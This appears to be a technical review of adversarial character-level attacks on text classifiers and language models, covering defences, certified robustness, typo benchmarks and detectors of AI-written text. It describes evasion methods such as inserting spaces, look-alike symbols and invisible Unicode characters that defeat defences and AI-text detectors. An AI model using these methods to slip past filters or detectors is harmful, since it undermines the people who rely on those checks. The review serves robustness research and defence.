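1. Take the 100,000 most frequent words and link any two that share a possible misspelling. "At" and "aunt" are linked because one edit turns either of them into "aut".
2. Group linked words into clusters.
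3. Assign each misspelling to the cluster of the most frequent word it could have come from.
4. Replace every word in a text with the most frequent word of its cluster, and train the classifier on the result. Any string that is neither in the list nor a permitted misspelling of a listed word becomes a blank.

The simplest clustering puts all words that are linked, even indirectly, into one cluster. "At" and "about" then get the same code although they share no misspelling, because the rare word "abet" shares one with each. This is very stable, but it throws away a lot of information. The better version balances two aims. Stability is

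−Σ ρ(w) × |B(w)|

where ρ(w) is the frequency of word w and B(w) is the set of codes that its misspellings can reach. It is highest when every word can reach only one code. The second aim, fidelity, is to keep words apart. Under Jones and colleagues' formula, merging two single words with frequencies a and b costs 2ab/(a + b). If both words make up 0.5% of ordinary text, the cost is 0.005. If one of them is as rare as one word in a million, the cost is about 0.000002, so it makes sense to sacrifice "abet" and keep "at" and "about" apart.

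The codes make it possible to check every permitted attack. "The movie was miserable" has 431,842,320 permitted versions, but most of them map to the same codes. If two words in a sentence each have two possible codes and the rest have one, only four encoded sentences need testing. For 66% of short film reviews, there was only one encoded sentence, so no permitted misspelling could change the model's answer.

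With this defence, BERT was right on every permitted version of a text 71.3% of the time, averaged over the six tasks. This figure is exact, whereas a better search could lower the 35.3% for the word recogniser. But accuracy without any attack was only 76.1%, ten points below ordinary BERT. On RTE, where the model decides whether one sentence follows from another, accuracy over all permitted versions was 49.8%, no better than guessing between the two answers. A small gap between accuracy with and without attack doesn't by itself show that a defence works well, because a model that always gave the same answer would have no gap.

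### Relaxing one constraint

Abad Rocamora and colleagues attacked both defences with Charmer, using BERT and short film reviews. They first applied five constraints from the two papers: Charmer could not edit a word twice, change a word's first letter, change its last letter, edit words of fewer than four letters, or use any characters except lowercase English letters. Then they dropped the constraints one at a time. The table shows Charmer's success rate.

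| Constraints | Word recognition | Robust encodings |
|---|---|---|
| All five | 70.34% | 0.96% |
| Without "lowercase letters only" | 99.22% | 98.09% |
| Without "keep the first letter" | 98.58% | 88.93% |
| Without "keep the last letter" | 93.91% | 71.72% |
| Without "no word twice" | 74.09% | 5.46% |
| Without "skip short words" | 74.61% | 0.96% |
| None | 100% | 100% |

The encodings look almost unbreakable in the first row, where the rate of 0.96% is about seven of 732 reviews. Allowing symbols other than lowercase letters raised the count to about 718.

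The main reason is that both defences split text into words at spaces, so a space inside a word produces two fragments, which the defence "corrects" separately. In one review, Charmer replaced the "u" in "astounding" with a space, and the encodings turned "asto nding" into "also nothing", which removed the praise. The word recogniser likewise turned "ch rming" into "cold running". Punctuation and foreign letters cause a different problem for the encodings. A string such as "æharming" is not on the list of permitted misspellings, so the encodings replace the whole word with a blank, much as an undefended word-level model would.

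Without constraints, Charmer needed an average of 1.28 edits against the model defended by the word recogniser and 1.47 against plain BERT, so the recogniser seems to have helped the attacker slightly.

These results are consistent with Jones and colleagues' guarantee, which held for the edits it covered but did not cover spaces. Their exhaustive check on short film reviews gave 83.1% accuracy without an attack and 80.7% in the worst case, so the best possible attack within their rules would succeed on about 2.9% of the correctly labelled texts. Charmer's success rate of 0.96% is below that limit.

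A tester who had run a thousand attacks of the permitted kind, with every type of letter edit and every choice of word, would still have concluded that the encodings were nearly perfect, because those attacks can't reveal a weakness to other kinds of attack. Adding one crude attack of a different kind, such as inserting spaces, would have been more useful.

Both defence papers had already justified the constraints by citing studies in which people could understand jumbled words if the first and last letters stayed in place. On this view, the constraints describe a realistic attacker, who has to keep the text readable, so a defence doesn't need to work on unreadable text. Abad Rocamora and colleagues answer that a text can keep its overall meaning even if a reader can't make out one of its words.

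The reading studies are a fair argument for protecting the outer letters, but not a conclusive one, since most people can read "tacting" as "acting" in a film review. They don't justify banning spaces and punctuation. "Asto nding" is easy to read, and people were splitting words to get past filters long before these defences existed. The ban is therefore one of the hardest of the five constraints to justify, and it is the one that mattered most to the encodings.

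There is also no easy fix. Jones and colleagues encode each word separately, so they can add new misspellings of a word by making the clusters larger, though this reduces accuracy somewhat. But a space changes the number of words, and their method doesn't allow for that. Abad Rocamora and colleagues conclude that adversarial training is more promising.

### Guarantees for every string within a limit

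Even a varied test covers only the texts that somebody tried, whereas certified robustness covers all texts within a limit. A certified radius of r means that no text within distance r of the original changes the model's answer. This holds for any attack, including those not yet invented. No adversarial examples exist within that radius, so the claim doesn't depend on collecting a diverse set of them.

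Jones and colleagues' exhaustive check guarantees robustness to one family of misspellings. They compare it with an earlier method from 2019, which calculates how much a network's scores can change when the input changes. That method guaranteed 74.9% accuracy on short film reviews against three character substitutions, but it did not cover insertions or deletions, and it does not work with BERT.

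Huang, Marchant and colleagues (2024), in *CERT-ED*, cover insertions, deletions and substitutions together, and their method works with any classifier. It relies on deleting words at random:

1. Make many copies of the text and delete each word in each copy with probability p.
2. Classify all the copies. The label with the most votes is the answer.
3. From the votes, calculate a lower bound A on the true share of the winning label and an upper bound B on the share of the runner-up.
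4. The certified radius is r = log_p(1 − (A − B)/2), rounded down.

If an attacker replaces r words, all of them are deleted with probability p^r, and the remaining text could equally have come from the original. The attacker can influence only the other copies, a share of 1 − p^r. In the worst case, all of these switch from the winning label to the runner-up.

For example, let p be 0.9, A be 0.95 and B be 0.04. If the attacker replaces five words, all five disappear from 0.9⁵ = 59% of the copies, so the attack affects the other 41%. The winning label keeps at least 0.95 − 0.41 = 0.54 of the votes and the runner-up gets at most 0.04 + 0.41 = 0.45, so the answer doesn't change. With six words, the attack affects 47% of the copies, and the winning label's share could fall to 0.48 while the runner-up's rises to 0.51. The formula gives 5.76, which rounds down to a radius of 5.

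When p is 0.9, a 38-word news item keeps only about four words. Surprisingly, when Huang and colleagues trained RoBERTa on texts shortened in this way, it still identified the topic of 91.72% of news items. When p was 0.99, most items had no words left and accuracy fell to 25%, the same as guessing among four topics. The table shows the results for p = 0.9 on five datasets. LUN and SatNews are collections for detecting unreliable news.

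| Dataset | Average words | Accuracy of ordinary RoBERTa | Accuracy with CERT-ED | Median certified radius |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AG's News | 38 | 94.84% | 91.72% | 3 |
| IMDB film reviews | 231 | 93.47% | 88.26% | 2 |
| Spam emails | 228 | 98.02% | 97.81% | 6 |
| LUN | 270 | 99.16% | 98.28% | 6 |
| SatNews | 385 | 94.22% | 93.18% | 5 |

A model can have a large certified radius for a text and still mislabel it, so certified accuracy at radius r counts only the texts that the model labels correctly and whose radius is at least r. Huang and colleagues plot certified accuracy as curves, but a minimum can be calculated from the table. At least half of the emails have a radius of 6 or more, and the model mislabels 2.2% of emails, so certified accuracy at six edits is at least 47.8%. The same calculation gives at least 41.7% for AG's News at three edits and at least 38.3% for film reviews at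 two.

### Words, characters and cost

The certificates in these results count edits in whole words. Any change inside a word is one edit, whether "charming" becomes "chraming", "ch@rm1ng" or "dreadful". Changing a character to a space, as in turning "astounding" into "asto nding", counts as two word edits because it replaces one word and adds another. No single character edit counts as more than two word edits. A radius of r words therefore covers any r character edits that leave the spaces alone, or any r/2 character edits (rounded down) if spaces can change too.

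For at least half of the news items, no single character edit can change the answer, not even the added space that defeated the robust encodings. This improvement is modest, since the median radius of 3 is below the 3.68 edits that Charmer needed on average against ordinary BERT.

Huang and colleagues point out that one could delete single characters instead of words, and so count edits in characters directly, but they don't test this. Deleting nine characters out of ten would leave only scattered letters, and a classifier seems unlikely to learn much from them.

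The certificates need a lot of computation. Huang and colleagues classify 1,000 thinned copies of each text to get the answer and another 4,000 to get the radius. On a powerful graphics card, this took 2.4 seconds per news item and 5.8 seconds per SatNews article. That would add up to a lot of computing time for a platform that checks millions of comments a day, though it could skip the radius and run only the first 1,000 classifications. Training takes less computation than usual because the thinned texts are short.

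Random deletion also helps against attacks that go beyond the certified radius. DeepWordBug reduced ordinary RoBERTa's accuracy on news items from 94.5% to 43.5%, and CERT-ED's from 92.0% to 56.9%. On spam emails, accuracy under attack was 80.2% without the defence and 94.3% with it. Huang and colleagues used only 100 copies per text in these tests to save time.

Other certificates cover different sets of changes, which makes them difficult to compare. RanMASK, the main rival in the study, hides random words instead of deleting them and covers only substitutions, so one inserted word voids its guarantee. Text-CRS covers insertions and deletions, but Huang and colleagues calculate that it would certify no edits at all for texts of more than two words, because it limits how far words may move. Deleting the first word of a 40-word text shifts all the others, for a total of 78 places by its measure,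 and the limit is at most 40. Huang and colleagues, whose own method competes with Text-CRS, converted its certificate from the terms in which it was originally stated, so their result shows only that Text-CRS is a poor fit for edit distance.

### What certificates leave out

CERT-ED's certificates are statistical because they come from a sample of thinned copies. Huang and colleagues set the confidence level at 95%, so up to one certificate in twenty could be wrong. Jones and colleagues' check doesn't have this uncertainty, but it covers a much narrower set of edits.

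The maximum radius also does not rise with the length of the text. Even if every copy gets the same label, A − B can't exceed 1, so the radius can't exceed log_p(1/2). That is 3 words when p is 0.8, 6 when p is 0.9 and 13 when p is 0.95. Thirteen words are a third of a typical news item but only 3% of a SatNews article. An attacker who misspells one word in every sentence of a long article will soon exceed the certified radius, although a reader would see only careless typing. Replacing every Latin "a" with its Cyrillic look-alike would also change far more words than any of these certificates cover.

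For long texts, p can be raised further, but this lowers accuracy. With p at 0.99, the median radius for SatNews rose to 16 and accuracy fell from 93.18% to 85.81%.

An edit within the limit may also change the correct answer. Removing "not" from "the film is not good" takes one word edit. If a sentiment classifier has a certified radius of 1 or more for that sentence, it must give "the film is good" the same label, and one of the two answers is wrong. Huang and colleagues acknowledge that a single adjective can decide the sentiment of a text, while the signs of fake news are usually spread over a whole article. A large certified radius is therefore more useful in a spam filter than in a model that labels short reviews.

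## Character edits in robustness tests of language models

Certificates require thousands of classifications per text, and the 2025 and 2026 evaluations of large language models use samples of edited texts instead. Some researchers edit random characters at a fixed rate to estimate a model's average performance on noisy text. Others search for the most damaging edits to estimate its worst-case performance.

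### Why the two kinds of number differ

At most 1,204 strings are within one edit of the review "a warm and funny film". Suppose a classifier mislabels 12 of them. For the same model and text, a random edit then causes an error about 1% of the time, while an attack that tries every edit always succeeds.

Write q(x) for the share of permitted edits that change the correct answer on text x. Over a collection of texts,

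average failure rate = mean of q(x)

worst-case failure rate = share of texts with q(x) > 0

The worst-case rate is never lower than the average, but the average gives little indication of how much higher it is. If q, the share of edits that break a text, is 1% for every text, the average is 1% and the worst case is 100%. If q is 100% for one text in a hundred and 0% for the others, both rates are 1%.

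Testing several randomly edited versions of each text narrows the gap between random testing and adversarial search. If each version independently has probability q of making the model fail, the chance that at least one of m versions does so is 1 − (1 − q)^m. When q is 1%, this chance passes 50% at 69 versions. A random test that counts a text as broken if any version fails is therefore a crude search for adversarial examples.

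Hummel, Skabo and Abusaqer (2026), in *Evasion Attacks*, compare results from the two designs. The accuracy of their handwritten-digit classifier fell from 98.63% to 0.41% under attack, while their spam filter never classified an edited spam message as legitimate. They conclude that vulnerability depends strongly on whether the input is an image or a text. But the image attack followed the model's gradient, while the text edits were fixed in advance and consisted of a few substitutions such as "netw0rk cust0mer", some extra spaces and a polite closing phrase. They acknowledge that the text test involved no search, so it can't support a comparison with the image attack. The test also used only a small set of messages. If a filter catches all of ten edited spam messages, its true failure rate could still be as high as 26% (at 95% confidence).

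In *How Perturbations Propagate*, Chan, Liu and colleagues (2026) isolated the effect of searching by comparing searched replacements with random ones at the same positions. They replaced whole tokens rather than characters, at random positions in 300 passages. For each position, the search used HotFlip's gradient method to shortlist 50 replacements, tested them, and kept the one that increased the model's loss most. When up to 30% of tokens could be replaced, the loss of GPT-2, a language model from 2019, rose from 3.92 to 8.52 with random tokens and to 11.03 with searched ones. Searched tokens raised the loss more than random ones in all six models tested, at both the 5% and 30% limits.

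Even the searched figure is only a lower bound on the model's vulnerability, because the search tried a limited number of candidates at random positions. GPT-2's loss was 8.91 with one candidate per position and 11.65 with 100. A better search may find edits that raise the loss further.

### Assembling a test from parts

TextAttack is an open-source library that builds attacks from interchangeable parts. *TextAttack* (2020) describes four of these parts. The table shows how a tester could use them to run a searched test and a random test on the same classifier.

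| Part | Searched test | Random test |
|---|---|---|
| Goal: what counts as success | Any wrong label | Any wrong label |
| Constraints: which edits are valid | At most three edits, none to numbers | The same |
| Transformation: the edits to try | Swaps and deletions | The same |
| Search: how to choose among them | Rank the words, then edit the top ones | Pick three edits at random |

Because only the last row differs, any difference in the results comes from the search. *Searching for a Search Method* (2020) compares search algorithms the same way, by running them on the same "search spaces", its term for the sets of texts that the transformation and constraints allow.

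In a worked example from the library's documentation, *What is an adversarial attack in NLP?*, DeepWordBug attacks a classifier of film reviews. The classifier labelled 157 of 200 reviews correctly. The attack succeeded on 128 of those, which lowered accuracy from 78.5% to 14.5%. On average, it changed 15.5% of the words in a review, about three in a typical review of 19, and made 32.7 queries. It would be useful to also run a random test with three misspellings per review, similar to the random test that Gao and colleagues ran on their news classifier.

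### Realistic and naive typos

Most evaluations of language models use random edits, so their results depend on what the generator treats as a typo. *Evaluating Robustness of Large Language Models Against Multilingual Typographical Errors* introduces MulTypo, a generator that imitates typing in 12 languages:

1. It picks a word at random, favouring longer ones. It skips numbers, whether in digits or in words.
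2. It picks a position in the word, never the first letter and more often a late one.
3. It replaces, deletes or swaps a letter (28.25% of the time each) or inserts one (15.25%). New letters come from neighbouring keys, and it swaps two letters only if a typist would use different hands for them.
4. It repeats this until the number of typos reaches a chosen share of the number of words.

At least 15 people per language judged 30 sentences, half from MulTypo and half from a naive generator that ignores the keyboard. In English, they found 10.0 of MulTypo's 15 sentences natural on average, compared with 4.8 of the naive ones. MulTypo did significantly better in every language except Arabic.

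The researchers then tested Gemma 3 4B, a small model from Google, with both generators and with real errors from Wikipedia's edit history. The table shows the percentage of school maths problems it solved, averaged over four languages.

| Typo rate | Naive typos | Wikipedia errors | MulTypo |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 46.9 | 53.3 | 53.8 |
| 40% | 26.0 | 36.2 | 42.7 |
| 70% | 12.0 | 16.4 | 38.8 |

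In the paper's own results, MulTypo had the mildest effect of the three in 12 of 15 comparisons across five tasks and three rates, although the paper describes its effect as generally between those of the other two. MulTypo's errors may look natural to people but still be milder than the errors people make.

Some entries in the Wikipedia list complicate the comparison because they replace a word with another that has a different meaning. The naive and Wikipedia methods may also alter numbers, which MulTypo never does. If they do, some of their maths problems no longer have the original answer, which would help to explain why the gap is so wide in maths. The scores were much closer in reading comprehension at the 70% rate, at 56.2 for naive typos, 52.7 for Wikipedia errors and 61.9 for MulTypo.

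The main evaluation covered 18 models. Including examples in the prompt improved scores but not robustness, and training models to follow instructions didn't improve robustness either. The effect of typos varied a lot by language. With a 10% typo rate, the average score of the Gemma models rose by 2.0% in English and fell by 11.9% in Russian, while the average for Alibaba's Qwen models fell by 17.5% in Bengali.

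These results combine four kinds of slip on a physical keyboard into one score. A claim about typing errors in general would also need results from phones and from languages in which people don't type the final characters directly. *Evaluating the Robustness of Japanese LLMs to IME-Related and Typographical Errors* (2026) notes that most typo studies focus on English and pay little attention to errors specific to Japanese, where software converts what the user types into the written characters.

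In Korean, each written syllable is a block of two or more letters, called jamo. *Quantifying and Mitigating Korean Jamo-Level Typographical Vulnerabilities in Large Language Models* (2026) finds that errors in these letters lower accuracy more than missing spaces do, including in Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite and the large Qwen3-235B. Regenerating the whole benchmark with two other random seeds changed mean scores by at most 0.07 points, and no single score varied by more than 0.57. An average can be this stable even if different questions fail each time, so the stability is not evidence that an attacker would find few weaknesses.

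### Stronger models and altered numbers

GPT-5.4 is the newest commercial model with full results in these studies, though stronger models have since come out. Zhu and colleagues tested it on four benchmarks, which cover yes/no questions about a passage, physical common sense, choosing the right continuation of a text, and school maths problems (GSM8K). They changed one character in 10% of the words. The table shows average accuracy as a percentage.

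| Model | Clean | Keyboard typos | Swaps |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.4, reasoning off | 90.8 | 81.5 | 85.8 |
| GPT-5.4, high reasoning | 90.5 | 75.8 | 81.8 |
| GPT-4o | 87.8 | 79.8 | 81.8 |
| Qwen3.5 9B | 86.9 | 73.2 | 70.2 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 69.6 | 55.0 | 53.9 |

Keyboard typos lowered GPT-5.4's score by 14.7 points with reasoning and 9.3 without, although reasoning might be expected to help a model work out the misspelt words. The commercial models answered only 100 questions per benchmark, so the difference amounts to about 22 questions out of 400. A larger test is needed to tell whether reasoning makes typos more harmful.

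The open models did worst on GSM8K, where their average accuracy was 61.9% with typos in 5% of the words and 19.1% with typos in 30%. Zhu and colleagues trace most of the failures on this benchmark to numbers, which a reader can't recover from the rest of the text. But an edit to a number can also change the problem. If "15 apples" becomes "16 apples" or "51 apples", the original answer is wrong, and a model that solves the new problem correctly gets no credit.

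MulTypo does not alter numbers, and Gemma 3 4B still solved 42.7% of its maths problems at a typo rate of 40%. The comparison with GSM8K is rough because the models and problems differ, but it suggests that altered numbers account for a good part of the collapse on GSM8K. Jain and colleagues similarly kept the code in programming tasks valid by putting typos only in the written description of each task.

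Results for one model are a poor guide to others. Tao and colleagues measured how much 18 language models differ in their response to noise. The spread between models was 2.0% of the mean when words were missing and 4.8% when characters were wrong. For nine models that turn sentences into vectors, the figures were 2.2% and 14.2%. Tao and colleagues attribute the wider spread for characters to differences between tokenisers.

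A model can be accurate on clean text and still be sensitive to typos. *Selecting Open-Weight Language Models for Zero-Shot Intent Classification* (2026) tested 41 models on identifying what a user wants. Qwen2 7B had the highest accuracy on clean text, 71.8%, but typos made it lose nearly nine times as many points as its successor, Qwen2.5 7B. The ratio is imprecise because it comes from 500 requests with one random set of typos, and a ratio becomes unstable when the smaller loss is close to zero.

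The evidence on whether larger models are more robust is mixed. In the MulTypo study, larger Gemma models lost a smaller share of their score than small ones. *LANTERN* (2026) finds no clear link between size and robustness across several benchmarks. On one reasoning benchmark, Microsoft's Phi-4 lost 9.79% of its score, while the much smaller Llama 3.2 1B improved slightly. Typos are unlikely to help a model reason, so small gains like this one probably reflect chance variation in the scores.

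### Noise after every letter

Zhuo, Ning and colleagues (2025) ran a much heavier test in *On the Ability of LLMs to Handle Character-Level Perturbations*. They wanted to stop students from pasting exam questions into a chatbot, so they inserted invisible Unicode symbols after every character. The question looks normal on the screen, but "the" becomes six tokens when one symbol follows each letter. The table shows the percentage of GSM8K problems that each of four models solved.

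| Model | Clean | 1 symbol per character | 2 symbols | 3 symbols |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-Reasoner | 94.4 | 88.5 | 80.0 | 70.6 |
| DeepSeek-Chat | 96.3 | 82.2 | 61.0 | 32.8 |
| Qwen3 30B, thinking | 95.6 | 57.5 | 7.0 | 2.2 |
| Llama 3.1 70B | 93.6 | 10.0 | 1.1 | 1.1 |

The symbols break words into single letters and add noise between the letters. Zhuo and colleagues tested the first effect alone by giving models clean text with one token per character. Qwen3 32B solved 93.0% of the problems, compared with 95.6% normally, and Llama 3.1 70B solved 88.3% instead of 93.6%. So for large models, most of the damage comes from the noise. Very small models also have trouble with the single letters, and Qwen3 0.6B fell from 58.9% to 24.0%.

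Zhuo and colleagues propose two mechanisms for coping with the noise. The first is explicit rewriting, in which the model writes out a clean version of the problem before solving it. With one symbol per character and thinking turned off, Qwen3 30B attempted this for 67.3% of the problems, and Llama 3.1 70B for only 5%. Qwen3 solved 93% of the problems it rewrote correctly and 28% of those it rewrote with mistakes, slightly below the 33% it solved without rewriting.

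Problems that are easy to rewrite may also be easy to solve, so these figures alone don't show that rewriting helps. But telling Qwen3 to remove the noise raised its overall accuracy from 43.4% to 66.0%, and showing it one worked example raised it to 78.8%. With the same changes, Llama's accuracy rose from 10.0% to 16.2% and 50.8%. Much of the gap between the two models in the main test therefore reflects what they do without instructions, and a different prompt would have changed their measured robustness.

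Zhuo and colleagues suggest a second, implicit mechanism, in which the model gradually recovers the meaning as it processes the text, partly through components that attend mainly to real characters. They present this as a hypothesis, and the evidence is indirect. The models wrote whole words, rather than copying the letters one at a time and skipping the symbols as the researchers had expected. Accuracy on noisy problems also fell when irrelevant text came first, whereas a simple skipping rule should work equally well on long texts. With the longest irrelevant introduction, Qwen3's score in thinking mode fell from 57.5% to 22.3%, though the introduction did no harm without the noise.

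These tests all used insertions, but accuracy depended heavily on which symbols were inserted and how regularly. Accuracy was 67.1% when the noise was a single invisible symbol and 2.2% when it was drawn from all 256 available symbols. Inserting the letter "A" once after each character reduced accuracy to 3.2%, because the tokeniser merged the "A"s with neighbouring letters. Varying the number of symbols between zero and two per character, while keeping the average at one, lowered the score in thinking mode from 57.5% to 45.7%.

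Insertions are also unusual because they keep every original letter. Zhuo and colleagues acknowledge that they didn't test deletions or substitutions, which remove information. Keeping the letters may be why rewriting worked so well for them, while Zhu and colleagues found that spelling checks and asking a model to repair the text did not consistently restore accuracy. A changed digit can't be repaired at all. But a developer could delete all 256 symbols with one line of code, so the low scores may not apply to a system that cleans its input first.

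### Similar outputs, different disruption

Besides comparing random and searched tokens, Chan and colleagues asked whether edits that change a model's output by similar amounts also disturb the model internally in the same way. They tested six kinds of change: random characters, keyboard typos, random tokens, random words, synonyms and shuffled tokens. They measured the change in output as the edit distance between the model's continuations of the clean and altered texts, divided by the length of the longer continuation. The table shows GPT-2 cases where this measure is similar.

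| Change | Rate | Change in output | Loss |
|---|---|---|---|
| Keyboard typos | 5% | 0.51 | 5.91 |
| Random characters | 5% | 0.54 | 6.10 |
| Shuffled tokens | 50% | 0.51 | 6.93 |
| Random words | 30% | 0.57 | 7.38 |
| Random tokens | 30% | 0.58 | 8.57 |

The loss varied widely between kinds of edit, even though the outputs changed by similar amounts. Random characters and typos left the model's activations least similar to those for clean text, while shuffling kept them fairly similar. At higher rates, character edits reduced the estimated number of dimensions in which the early layers' activations vary, and random tokens increased it most.

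The disruption seems to differ by type of perturbation, but the evidence is weaker for character edits than for the others. Chan and colleagues point out that a typo changes the number of tokens, so the similarity measure compares positions that no longer correspond and would fall even if the model understood the text perfectly. The loss is also hard to interpret. With random characters, it fell from 7.21 at a rate of 30% to 6.73 at 50%, although the output kept changing more. Very noisy text may be a monotonous series of short tokens, which are easier to predict. The models only continued passages, a task with no right answer, so a large change in output is not necessarily an error.

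Zhu and colleagues found that misspelt words attracted more than their share of attention, the mechanism by which a model draws on other tokens. They then tried restoring, inside the models, the attention pattern from the clean text, the clean token content, or both. In Llama 3.1 8B, where typos had lowered the GSM8K score by 34 points, restoring the content recovered 56% of the loss and restoring both recovered 71%. Restoring only the attention pattern increased the loss by 41%, presumably because the model attended to the right places but the content there was still wrong. Restoring both recovered about half of the loss in Mistral and Gemma, but not in Qwen. Each test used only 100 problems, so the percentages are very uncertain.

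Neither study shows that two kinds of character edit exploit different weaknesses.

### Compressed models and models that read bytes

Quantisation saves memory by storing a model's parameters with fewer bits, for example 4 instead of 16. In *Reliability Scaling Laws for Quantized Large Language Models*, Ayadi, Daróczi and colleagues (2026) tested whether quantisation makes models more fragile. They used nine kinds of character edit, including leetspeak, changes of case and added emojis, and six kinds of word edit, such as slang and translated words. Each prompt received 4 or 16 random edits.

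The 4-bit versions of Llama 3 8B stayed close to the original in accuracy. With some compression methods, the model's uncertainty also better predicted whether its answer was wrong. For a given amount of memory, 4-bit models had the highest accuracy on edited questions, partly because they can be larger. A 4-bit model with 32 billion parameters takes up about as much memory as a 16-bit model with 8 billion.

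The claims about scale rest on averages over all 15 edits, which can hide a serious weakness. If a model lost 30 points to three of the edits and nothing to the other 12, its average loss would be 6 points. The edits also differ in severity, since an emoji at the end of "What is the capital of France?" is a much milder test than 16 wrong letters in a question of 30 characters. The edits were random, so the study doesn't show whether quantised models resist an attacker. A test that searches for damaging edits, run on the original and quantised versions of one model, would answer that.

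Models that read bytes avoid the problem of broken tokens. In Altıntaş and colleagues' comparison of 14 models, the byte-level model had the smallest average loss on noise in several languages, at 18%. It needs far more tokens for the same text, so it takes more compute to run. Tao and colleagues found that a character-level model also stayed robust to character noise when trained with the same objective as the others.

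*Proxy Compression for Language Modeling* (2026) describes models that are trained mostly on compressed text but can read raw bytes afterwards. On clean programming problems, an ordinary model with a tokeniser solved 32.9% and a byte-level model 26.2%. On altered problems, the ordinary model solved 14.9% and the byte-level model 18.7%. A model trained with the new method solved 32.9% of the clean problems and 19.1% of the altered ones.

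However, these alterations were new function names, formatting changes, rewritten code and paraphrased descriptions. Formatting changes, such as extra spaces and indentation, made the biggest difference. The result shows that reading bytes helps with spacing in code, but extending it to typos would require a test with misspellings.

### Detectors of AI-written text

In tests of software that detects AI-written text, an edited AI-written article keeps the same label even if its meaning changes, because no edit makes it human-written. In *Modeling the Attack*, Teja, Yadagiri and colleagues (2025) tested such detectors on news articles with character, word and sentence changes.

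Their first detector was ModernBERT, a recent relative of BERT, adversarially trained on all of these changes. Their second, PIFE, first converts the text to a standard form, for instance by undoing common manipulations. It then measures how much this changed the text and gives the measurements to the classifier along with the original text. The table shows the percentage of AI-written articles each detector caught with its threshold set to wrongly flag 1% of human-written ones.

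| Change to the text | Adversarial training | PIFE |
|---|---|---|
| Invisible characters | 98.7 | 99.9 |
| Character deletions | 84.3 | 97.6 |
| Keyboard typos | 70.0 | 94.8 |
| Look-alike symbols | 43.5 | 92.1 |
| Mixed character edits | 59.3 | 91.2 |
| Mixed word edits | 53.3 | 88.7 |
| Mixed sentence edits | 48.8 | 82.6 |

Teja and colleagues conclude that adversarial training copes with surface noise and fails against changes that rewrite sentences. The lowest figure in their results for that detector, however, is for look-alike symbols, a character edit. Two character edits that are equally hard for a reader to see, invisible characters and look-alikes, gave the best and the worst result. An average over character edits would have concealed this. (With a threshold that allows 5% false accusations, mixed sentence edits do become the harder test.)

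Detectors without special training did far worse. The best of them, Binoculars, caught 85.7% of unaltered AI articles, but only 14.2% of those with mixed character edits and 0.5% of those with mixed sentence edits.

There are two reasons for caution about PIFE's lead. First, about 109 of the collection's 1,087 human-written articles were for testing. One per cent of that is a single article, so one unusual human author could shift the threshold and every figure in the table. Second, both detectors may do worse on kinds of change absent from their training, since adversarial training used the same kinds as the test, and protection against one kind often carries over poorly to another.

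The third concerns human authors who make typos. All the altered articles in the first detector's training data were AI-written. If PIFE was trained on the same mixture, it may treat signs of editing as signs of AI, and careless typists could be falsely accused of using AI. A test on human articles with ordinary typos would show whether this happens.

### What a sound report states

Testers should first list the families of character edits they used, with the exact rule for each. "Insertions" is too vague, because a model can keep most of its accuracy when one symbol is inserted and lose almost all of it when another is. Testers should also report whether they chose the edits at random or by search, and how many versions of each text they tried.

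An edit rate is ambiguous unless its unit is stated. The table applies the settings of several studies to a text of 40 five-letter words, which has 239 characters including spaces.

| Study or tool | Setting | Characters edited | Words affected |
|---|---|---|---|
| Zhu and colleagues | 10% of words | 4 | 10% |
| MulTypo | 10% typo rate | 4 | up to 10% |
| Chan and colleagues | 5% of characters | about 12 | about 23% |
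| Ayadi and colleagues | 4 or 16 edits | 4 or 16 | up to 10% or 40% |
| Tao and colleagues | 10% of characters | about 24 | about 41% |
| Zhuo and colleagues | 1 to 3 symbols per character | 239 to 717 | 100% |

A rate of 10% can therefore mean 4 edits or 24. Teja and colleagues give no rates, so readers can't tell whether look-alike symbols did more damage than typos because they are harder to handle or because there were more of them.

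Constraints matter just as much, particularly any rules about numbers, short words and spaces. Results should appear separately for each family, alongside the score on clean text and the number of texts.

Separate averages don't show whether different families of edits break the same texts. With reasoning on, keyboard typos lowered GPT-5.4's score by 14.7 points, and swaps lowered it by 8.7. If neither edit corrected any wrong answers, the share of questions that went from right to wrong under at least one of them could be between 14.7% and 23.4%. Publishing the result for each question would settle this and let others calculate the overlap with families they test later.

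People should answer a random sample of the edited questions without seeing the originals. They should also answer some unedited questions, since they make mistakes on those too. If a model's accuracy falls by 8 points on the edited questions, and the edits changed the right answer to 5% of them, up to 5 of those points may come from correct answers to the edited questions that were marked wrong.
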